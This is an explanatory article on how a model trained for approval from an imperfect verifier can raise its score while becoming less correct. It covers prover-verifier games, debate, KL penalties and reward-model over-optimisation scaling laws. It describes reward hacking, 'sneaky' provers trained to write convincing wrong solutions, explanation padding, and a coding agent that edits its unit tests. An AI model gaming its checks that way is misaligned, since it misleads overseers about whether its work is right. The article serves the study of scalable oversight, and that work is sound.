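# Over-optimisation of provers against verifiers in training games

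## Provers, verifiers and rewards for approval

Over-optimisation of provers against verifiers is a failure of AI training in which a model's answers win more approval from an imperfect checker while fewer of them are correct. The prover is the model being trained, which produces answers or arguments. The verifier is the model, program or person whose acceptance gives the prover its reward. Most practical verifiers make mistakes, so a prover rewarded only for acceptance is also rewarded when the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Researchers study the failure largely as part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily check.

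### A problem about ages

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of an experiment by the company's researchers, includes a grade-school problem about three people's ages. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9, so her father is 5 × 9 = 45.

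OpenAI also published two wrong solutions, both from a model instructed to be wrong and convincing. One gets Shawna's age right but then writes 5 × 9 = 36, so a reader can reject it by checking the multiplication. The other restates the problem accurately, gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, and finishes with 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, but the first 5 applies to the father, not to Shawna, and a reader can find this error only by comparing the solution with the problem.

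The known correct answer, 45, is the ground truth. Approval is the score that the verifier gives a solution, or the share of solutions that it accepts. A verifier that only repeats the multiplications would reject the 36 and accept the 75, which is a false positive (a wrong answer that passes). A false negative is a right answer that fails, as when a program that accepts only "45" rejects "forty-five". Correct arithmetic on misread quantities would be an exploit against the first verifier, which is a kind of output that it accepts for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right.

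### How training follows the score

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more probable. The set-up is simpler for language models than for a robot or a game-player. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the model's whole response to a prompt counts as one action, and that one prompt with one response makes a complete episode. The policy is the model viewed as a table of probabilities, one for every response it might give to a prompt.

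In a training step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each response with others to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, give its central formula:

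$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response to the prompt, $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all responses to that prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage $A_i$ raises the probability of that response, and a negative one lowers it. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the age problem, two ending in 45, one in 36 and one in 75, and the verifier checks only the multiplications. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each accepted solution therefore has an advantage of about +0.58, and the solution ending in 36 has about −1.73. The solution ending in 75 is reinforced as strongly as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

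A run can consist of thousands of such steps. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, and the last checkpoint may not be the best. Lambert reports that in instruction tuning, a stage that usually comes before reinforcement learning, teams often choose among checkpoints by testing them on questions kept out of the training data. This method requires a test that the developers trust.

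Developers also commonly subtract a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ averages, over responses that the policy itself writes, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. A response whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.02 contributes ln 20, or about 3. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a large value holds the model close to the reference, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the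 reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the errors of the model that computes it. But the penalty measures distance and nothing else. A new and correct way of solving the problem costs as much as a new exploit of equal distance.

### Where the score comes from

An exact checker, where one exists, is the most reliable source of a score. For the age problem, a short program can extract the final number and compare it with 45. For code, a program can run tests, and for a formal proof, a proof-checking language such as Lean can examine each step. Even these checkers have limits. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Such checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. Software tests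 tend to accept wrong programs, because they examine only some of what a program should do. A Lean proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may not capture the intended problem.

A scoring model is a network trained on examples to rate answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and trained verifiers to judge whether solutions were correct. They used the verifiers after training, to choose the highest-ranked of many candidate solutions, but the same kind of score can also serve as a reward during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scoring model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, so its score estimates what people prefer, which is only a proxy for what is correct.

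Prompting an existing language model to judge whether an answer is right takes even fewer resources, because the judge needs no separate training and the same model can judge very different tasks. However, its error rates can be high. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, one such verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, while a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. In another test, a scoring model called AceMath-7B-RM leaned towards rejection instead, passing only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejecting 39.2% of the correct ones.

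A person can also be the verifier, but people are slow and expensive, and their accuracy depends on how the prover writes. In an OpenAI study, evaluators checking solutions under a time limit made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to reach correct answers as on less optimised ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also raises the concern that an advanced system might learn to exploit people's biases.

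Developers who train against a verifier they know to be unreliable usually do so because nothing better is available. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values as tasks without an answer key. They observe that if reliable labels existed, developers would use them directly. They also expect that a natural way to train a new model is to let its predecessor judge it, which makes the verifier weaker than the prover by design. Their own experiments, however, use mathematics problems with known answers. In the runs with a model as judge, they leave these answers out of the reward and use them only to measure how far the judge's approval has diverged from correctness. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from such tasks, where researchers know the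 answers and can withhold them.

### Completeness and soundness

Two requirements on a verifier, usually called completeness and soundness, go back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They wrote that a procedure for proving theorems should make it possible to prove a true theorem (completeness), impossible to prove a false one (soundness), and easy to check the proof, however long it took to find. Their prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier has little, but it can ask questions and toss coins. They compared this kind of proof to one that a lecturer explains in class, rather than one written in a book.

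*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, journal version 1989) gives an example of how a weak verifier can check a claim without trusting the prover. The prover claims that a number *y* is not a square modulo *m*, meaning that no square number leaves remainder *y* when divided by *m*. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads it sends the prover a random square, and on tails it sends a random square multiplied by *y*. If the claim is true, the two kinds of number never coincide, and a sufficiently powerful prover can report every coin toss correctly. If the claim is false, both kinds are random squares and the prover can only guess. A false claim survives 20 tosses with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. This guarantee holds against every possible prover because it depends on the verifier's own secret coin tosses.

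*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's summary, applied both properties to language models. Completeness means that, for every problem, some prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover in the class considered, here models of the same family, can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. A verifier that accepts everything could be complete, but it would be useless because it would accept the 36 and the 75 along with the 45. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, but it is just as useless because it also rejects correct solutions.

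Soundness is much harder to establish than completeness for a trained network. An experimenter can show completeness by exhibiting one good prover, but soundness must hold against every prover in the class, including those nobody has trained yet, and no coin-toss argument covers them. Kirchner and colleagues therefore settled for approximate versions: high accuracy from the prover, high acceptance of its correct solutions, and few false positives under a limited set of attacks. A verifier that passes these tests may still fail against a prover that trains for longer.

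### Two families of game

In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover offers an answer or a message, and the verifier scores it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the framework for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Training rewards their verifier for reaching the right answer and their prover for getting the verifier to give a particular answer, whether or not it is right. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks there. If the image contains a plus sign, the prover sends its location and the verifier can confirm it. Otherwise, the prover sends the location of the most plausible-looking patch, which a well-trained verifier rejects. Whether training can be expected to reach this outcome depends partly on which player commits to a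 strategy first.

Kirchner and colleagues made the message a written solution to a grade-school problem and the verifier a much smaller language model, in their main runs about a thousandth of the prover's size. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round begins with the verifier, which learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect. The researchers then freeze it, so that it no longer changes, and train the prover against it. A prompt assigns the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful prover's task is to be convincing and correct, and the sneaky prover's to be convincing and incorrect. The rewards for both roles depend on the ground truth as well as on the verifier's score. In a separate variant the researchers removed the roles and the ground truth from the prover's reward, leaving

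$$R(z \mid x) = V(x, z)$$

where $V(x,z)$ is the verifier's score for solution $z$ to problem $x$. This is an approval-only reward. A solution ending in 75 earns more than one ending in 45 whenever the verifier scores it higher.

Debate adds an opponent to the game. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two models state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only needs to know enough to assess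 the last disputed point, and does not have to survey every destination.

Kenton and colleagues used a less symmetrical form that has become important for training. Alice, the prover, writes a solution, and Bob, the critic, critiques it. The verifier, called the judge in a debate, is a weaker frozen model that votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25, before any penalties for format or length. Against the solution ending in 75, a good critique would point to the line 3 × 5 and recall that Shawna is *three* times Aliya's age. The judge could then check one line instead of the whole solution. But a bad critique could equally persuade the judge to reject 45, and the judge's votes alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

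A critic can change the verifier's input, but Alice's reward still measures approval. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, under certain conditions, training against a fixed verifier raises the reward while correctness falls. Whether this happens in a given run depends on the verifier's errors, the prover's ability to find them, and when training stops. In the problem about ages, the question is which solutions a prover rewarded only for approval will write more often after some thousands of further steps, those ending in 45 or those ending in 75.

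## What counts as over-optimising against a verifier

Two curves over training give over-optimisation an exact definition. Researchers set aside problems that the prover never trains on, have each checkpoint solve them, and record two averages: $A(t)$, the approval that the verifier gives the solutions at training step $t$, and $C(t)$, the share of those solutions that match the ground truth. Over-optimisation has occurred between an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$ if

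$$A(t) > A(s) \quad \text{and} \quad C(t) < C(s)$$

Both curves usually rise at first, since solving more problems is one way to get more solutions accepted. They diverge at the step where $C$ peaks if $A$ keeps rising afterwards. When Kenton and colleagues trained a prover against a model judge without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising, while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. In a game with several rounds, each new verifier may score the same solutions differently, so approval at different steps is comparable only within a round.

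The method has a precedent in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained policies against a "proxy" reward model and scored them with a fixed "gold" model that stood in for human raters. They plotted the scores against KL divergence from the starting policy instead of training steps, and the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly defines over-optimisation as a regime where raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

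### Accuracy, false acceptances and judge MCC

Suppose a prover writes 100 solutions at an early checkpoint and 100 at a late one, and the verifier accepts or rejects each. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (TP) | 54 | 49 |
| Correct but rejected (FN) | 6 | 1 |
| Wrong but accepted (FP) | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 32 | 10 |
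| Approval | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Judge MCC | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Approval and accuracy are the values of $A$ and $C$ at each checkpoint. The false acceptance rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. It rises from 8 in 40 to 40 in 50. The rate alone can make a poor verifier look good, since a verifier that rejects every solution has a rate of zero.

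Judge MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient between the verifier's verdicts and the ground truth, takes both kinds of mistake into account:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{rejected} \times \text{correct} \times \text{wrong}}}$$

Each of the four words under the root stands for the number of solutions in that group. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. At the early checkpoint, the numerator is 54 × 32 − 8 × 6 = 1,680 and the denominator is about 2,378, which gives 0.71. At the late checkpoint, the numerator is 49 × 10 − 40 × 1 = 450 and the denominator is about 1,564, which gives 0.29. Kenton and colleagues use a fall in judge MCC as their working definition of reward hacking, the broader term for exploiting errors in a reward.

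With 100 solutions at each checkpoint, the 10-point fall in accuracy could be chance, because its standard error is about 7 points if the two sets of solutions are independent. With 1,000 solutions at each checkpoint, the standard error would be about 2 points. The jump in false acceptances is far too large to be chance, even with 100.

### Why a rising reward cannot show it

Approval mixes the prover's accuracy with the verifier's mistakes. For a verifier that answers yes or no,

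$$A = C\,a + (1 - C)\,f$$

where $a$ is the share of correct solutions that it accepts and $f$ is the false acceptance rate. Early in the example this is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and late it is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.89. A developer who measured the verifier's error rates early, assumed that they still held, and then saw approval of 0.89 would calculate that 99% of the solutions were correct. The true figure is 50%.

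Good and bad runs can also have very similar approval curves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions and rewarded them for meeting the criteria on a checklist. One language model checked the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked them for evaluation only. In all four main runs, the training verifier's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation before it. The panel's scores rose along with that reward when the training verifier was strong, but levelled off partway through training when it was weak.

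Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, removed the need for a panel by choosing a task with a computable true score. Their model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action, citing features of the request such as the tool or the user's role. A program could work out which features settled each decision. They trained the model against a verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three settled the decision. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, but judged by the verifier's final score of 0.940 alone, the training would have looked successful.

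### Five failures that are easily confused with it

**Random verifier noise.** A verifier can make many mistakes without giving the prover anything to exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection then stay constant through training. Systematic errors also depend on other features of the problem and the response, so their rates can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. With constant rates, approval is a linear function of correctness, $A = f + (a - f)\,C$. As long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones ($a > f$), expected approval can rise only if correctness does.

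The difference $a - f$ is Youden's J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived that under group-normalised training, wrong solutions die out if J is positive, with noise affecting only the speed, and take over if J is negative. A negative J would meet the two-curve definition from the first step, without the prover finding any exploit. But a developer could discover it before training by testing the verifier on some labelled answers.

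The experimental evidence on noise is mixed. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and inverted all the test results for a group of responses with a fixed probability. At rates up to 20%, average performance stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free 0.890, although the 95% interval at 20% included a loss of 2.9 points. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found signs of collapse on competition mathematics after 400 steps of training on mislabelled data, while a model trained on clean data kept improving. Part of the disagreement may arise because a wrong label that stays attached to its problem is a systematic error by Egashira and colleagues' definition. Random noise can still do damage. When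 Arunkumar and colleagues made their verifier misread each feature with probability 15%, the true score fell to 0.678, but the verifier's scores were about 0.15 below the true score, whereas padding had pushed them above it.

**Memorising training problems.** A prover that has memorised 45 as the answer to the problem about Aliya's family may still write 45 when Aliya's age is changed to 4 and the right answer becomes 60. Its reward is then higher on training problems than on new ones, even if the verifier never makes a mistake. Exploits, by contrast, tend to carry over to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a much larger gap between training and validation reward when an answer key supplied the reward than when a model judge did. Training on a fifth of the data widened the gap further, again mostly with the answer key. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions,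 whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Both curves therefore need to be measured on problems outside the training set, because memorised answers would keep accuracy high on the training problems and could hide a fall in accuracy on new ones.

**Loss of legibility.** Solutions can become unreadable while their answers stay right, as Kirchner and colleagues found when they rewarded a prover for correctness alone. This change does not lower the correctness curve. Accuracy, and therefore the reward, did drop sharply at 8,000 steps in that run, because the solutions had grown until they hit the length limit.

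**Tampering with the scoring code.** Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that modifies the unit tests meant to check its work. As in over-optimisation, more programs can pass while fewer of them work. But an over-optimised program passes the original tests through a gap in what they cover, whereas the tampering agent has changed the tests. Running an untouched copy of the tests on the saved programs distinguishes the two cases.

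**False rejection.** In a debate, a critic may persuade the judge to reject correct answers. Suppose the early judge in the table now accepts only 30 of the 60 correct solutions and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. Judge MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.47, as it might under over-optimisation, but approval also falls, from 0.62 to 0.32. The critic is exploiting the judge, and the prover's accuracy is unchanged.

### Hard cases for the definition

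Judge MCC can fall while accuracy is still rising, and sometimes this is mere arithmetic. Let the early verifier keep its error rates while the prover improves to 90 correct solutions in 100. The verifier accepts 81 of those and 2 of the 10 wrong ones, and judge MCC drops from 0.71 to 0.56 although the verifier is no worse at its job. The reason is clear if the coefficient is written as

$$\text{MCC} = (a - f)\sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{A(1-A)}}$$

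which depends on how common correct answers are as well as on the error rates. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC because class imbalance affects it less than it affects the judge's plain accuracy, but "less" does not mean "not at all".

A fall in MCC is more worrying when the false acceptance rate rises. Suppose a checkpoint produces 65 correct solutions and 35 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 63 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Accuracy is up five points from the early checkpoint, but the false acceptance rate has tripled to 0.60 and judge MCC has fallen to 0.48. The prover is learning both mathematics and how to exploit the verifier. This would count as reward hacking under Kenton and colleagues' definition, but it is not yet over-optimisation under the two-curve definition. The two-curve test is better for judging whether training has made the prover worse, but the error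 rates can give an earlier sign that it might.

Before they read a run's curves, developers have to decide whether a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as correct. A prover could solve the age problem by writing 3 × 5 = 15 and then 15 × 3 = 45, which swaps the two relationships but still gives the father's age. If only the final answer matters, this solution is correct, and a run that produces more like it has not over-optimised. If the reasoning also matters, the run may have over-optimised. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a verifier that checked only whether an explanation named the right decision. Before training, they gave it pairs of explanations of different quality, and it did no better than chance at picking the better one. During training it soon gave every explanation full marks, and 137 of 150 steps then produced no learning signal. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714,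 which is within the margin of error, but in one replication the same kind of verifier left the model 0.094 below one trained on the exact score.

A plateau in accuracy without a fall does not count as over-optimisation, even when an exploit causes it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one. By about step 50 the false acceptance rate was near 1, so almost every response in a group earned the same reward. The advantages were therefore close to zero, and learning stalled. Accuracy never collapsed, but it settled below the level the same models reached with an error-free verifier. This lost improvement is visible only by comparison with a third curve, from a run with accurate rewards.

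Whether a run has levelled off or declined can also depend on how quality is measured. In the weak-verifier medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's score levelled off, but on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The researchers also tracked an exploitation rate, which is the weighted share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. It rose from 39% to 65% over the run.

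## Why approval alone should be expected to fail

A prover can over-optimise without any intention to deceive. The argument for expecting it to do so under an approval-only reward has four premises:

1. The verifier gives high scores to some wrong outputs.
2. Training samples many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
3. Beyond some point, the prover can gain approval more cheaply from accepted errors than from further correct solutions.
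4. Among outputs that the verifier scores equally, the reward does not favour the correct ones.

If all of these hold, further training eventually leads to errors. Correctness rises at first, while most wrong answers still score badly. Later, the verifier rejects few of the prover's answers, and most of the remaining gain in score comes from outputs that the verifier overrates. In a blog post about their experiments, Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a language-model judge is often easier than solving the task. A prover that cannot solve a problem can still learn to imitate the layout and tone of solutions that pass.

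### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows how the premises combine. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $Z$ does not depend on the policy, training can improve only the last term. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, which gives

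$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

The policy that maximises the objective weights each output by its starting probability times the exponential of pressure times score. The pressure $\lambda$ is high when the penalty is weak. Nobody can compute this policy for a real language model, because $Z$ sums over every possible response, and a training run only moves towards it.

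Suppose that at the start, 60% of a prover's outputs on a problem are correct, 39.9% are ordinary wrong answers and 0.1% are exploits. The verifier scores these 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively. At a pressure of 5, the weights are 0.6 × e⁴ ≈ 32.8, 0.399 × e¹ ≈ 1.1 and 0.001 × e⁵ ≈ 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table.

| Pressure | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Exploit | Mean approval | KL divergence |
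|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 8.9 | 98.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 91.7% | under 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 16.8% | under 0.1% | 83.2% | 0.97 | 5.38 |

Approval keeps rising as pressure increases, while correctness peaks at a pressure of about 8.9 and then collapses. The exploit becomes more common than the correct solutions at a pressure of about 32, where its higher score has made up for its being 600 times rarer at the start.

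A rare exploit is easy to miss before training. A developer who inspected 200 outputs from the starting model would have about an 82% chance of seeing none. The verifier would also look good, since it gives wrong answers a mean score of only 0.20. At a pressure of 5, the exploit's share has quadrupled, but nobody would worry about it because accuracy has risen from 60% to 96%. Each further 11.5 units of pressure multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct solutions by ten.

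The location of the peak follows from how the correct share $C$ changes with pressure:

$$\frac{dC}{d\lambda} = C\,(s_C - A)$$

Here $s_C$ is the score of correct solutions and $A$ is mean approval. Correctness rises while correct solutions score above the average and falls once the average exceeds their score, which in this case happens at 0.80. Khalaf and colleagues give the general condition that the covariance between score and true quality is zero at the turning point.

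They distinguish four possible shapes for the curve of true quality: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. Their claim that the curve can turn at most once, whatever the true reward, is too general. Suppose the exploit scores 0.9, and one output in a billion is an unusually polished correct solution that scores 1.0. Correctness then rises, falls to about 5% at a pressure of 100, and rises again to above 99% at 200. A limit of one turn is guaranteed only if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, as in the table's example. In practice, few developers would keep training through a collapse in the hope of a recovery.

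### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the standard measurement of this pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights.

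They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The gold score starts at zero. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain, and $\beta$ describes how fast that gain shrinks (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

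The researchers chose the formula for best-of-$n$ after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which was a demanding test. The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so this sixtyfold increase in samples raised the divergence from about 6 to about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, because its slope is infinite at the origin and so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

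Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ could fit every proxy size, which suggests that a larger proxy mainly delays the fall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the expected gold score would still rise with the proxy score. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which the models they tested were too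 weak to do.

The KL penalty gave no protection beyond limiting how far the policy moved. At a given divergence, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score, so its effect resembled that of stopping training early. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall occurs with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using checklists to compute the reward. The model's gold score on a separate, harder medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. In the equivalent science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment, where developers train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model.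 *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, in this setting, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one: the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Allowing more divergence than about $\log M$ gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Data is therefore a slow remedy: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The experiments support slow growth more clearly than this exact form. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992.

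The largest revision concerns policy size. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories, with a language-model judge choosing between pairs of stories and a larger judge serving as the gold standard. When the training judge reasoned before answering, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460-step run, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When it answered immediately, larger policies did better. A more capable prover may therefore peak sooner, but this depends on the verifier.

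The same experiments show that a verifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it will perform once a policy is trained against it. On a fixed set of stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy, by its peak gold rating, in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Their gold judge also answers immediately and might share the biases of similar judges. When a different model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

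### Exact checkers

Exact checkers may overrate few wrong outputs, but rarity alone is weak protection. If the exploit in the table were 100 times rarer, it would still overtake the correct solutions, at a pressure of 55 instead of 32. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy identical to the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. With enough samples, the true reward from best-of-$n$ still fell.

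The better reason to trust an exact checker is that it gives every correct answer full marks, so no exploit can score higher. If the correct solutions and the exploit both scored 1.0, their ratio would stay at 600 to 1 however strong the optimisation pressure, and accuracy would approach 99.8%. In the exponential formula, correctness can fall only if some wrong outputs score above the average correct one. This easily happens when a judge's reward is a share of votes, because a polished error may win eight votes out of eight and an awkward correct solution only six.

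Real training can turn out worse than the formula predicts, because a gradient step changes weights that all outputs share. Moya and colleagues prove that such a step can move probability from correct answers to accepted errors even when both have a reward of 1. Still, the argument is much weaker for exact checkers than for judges that give graded scores.

### Verifiers with no reachable exploit

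A strong enough verifier might leave no exploit that training can find, so accepted errors would never become easier to produce than correct solutions. The exponential formula allows for this, because an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. A run that samples ten million outputs will also probably never draw one whose probability is one in a trillion. Some experiments support this possibility. Kirchner and colleagues found no exploit within 8,000 steps against retrained verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

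Neither result rules out an exploit. The search in the first covered only a few kinds of attack and a fixed number of steps. A starting probability of one in a trillion may also rise during training, because reinforcing a mild exaggeration can make a stronger one more likely. Improving the reward and the model also tends to leave some reward hacking in place. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best combination of model size, reward design and data still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9%.

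Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to the process to prevent it. Their experiments offer some support, since the prover learned to exploit the judge in every set-up without a critic. But those judges were weaker than the trained prover and the tasks were all mathematics, so the experiments provide little evidence about a verifier far more capable than its prover. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a run without exploits didn't optimise strongly enough.

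### Settings where correctness does not fall

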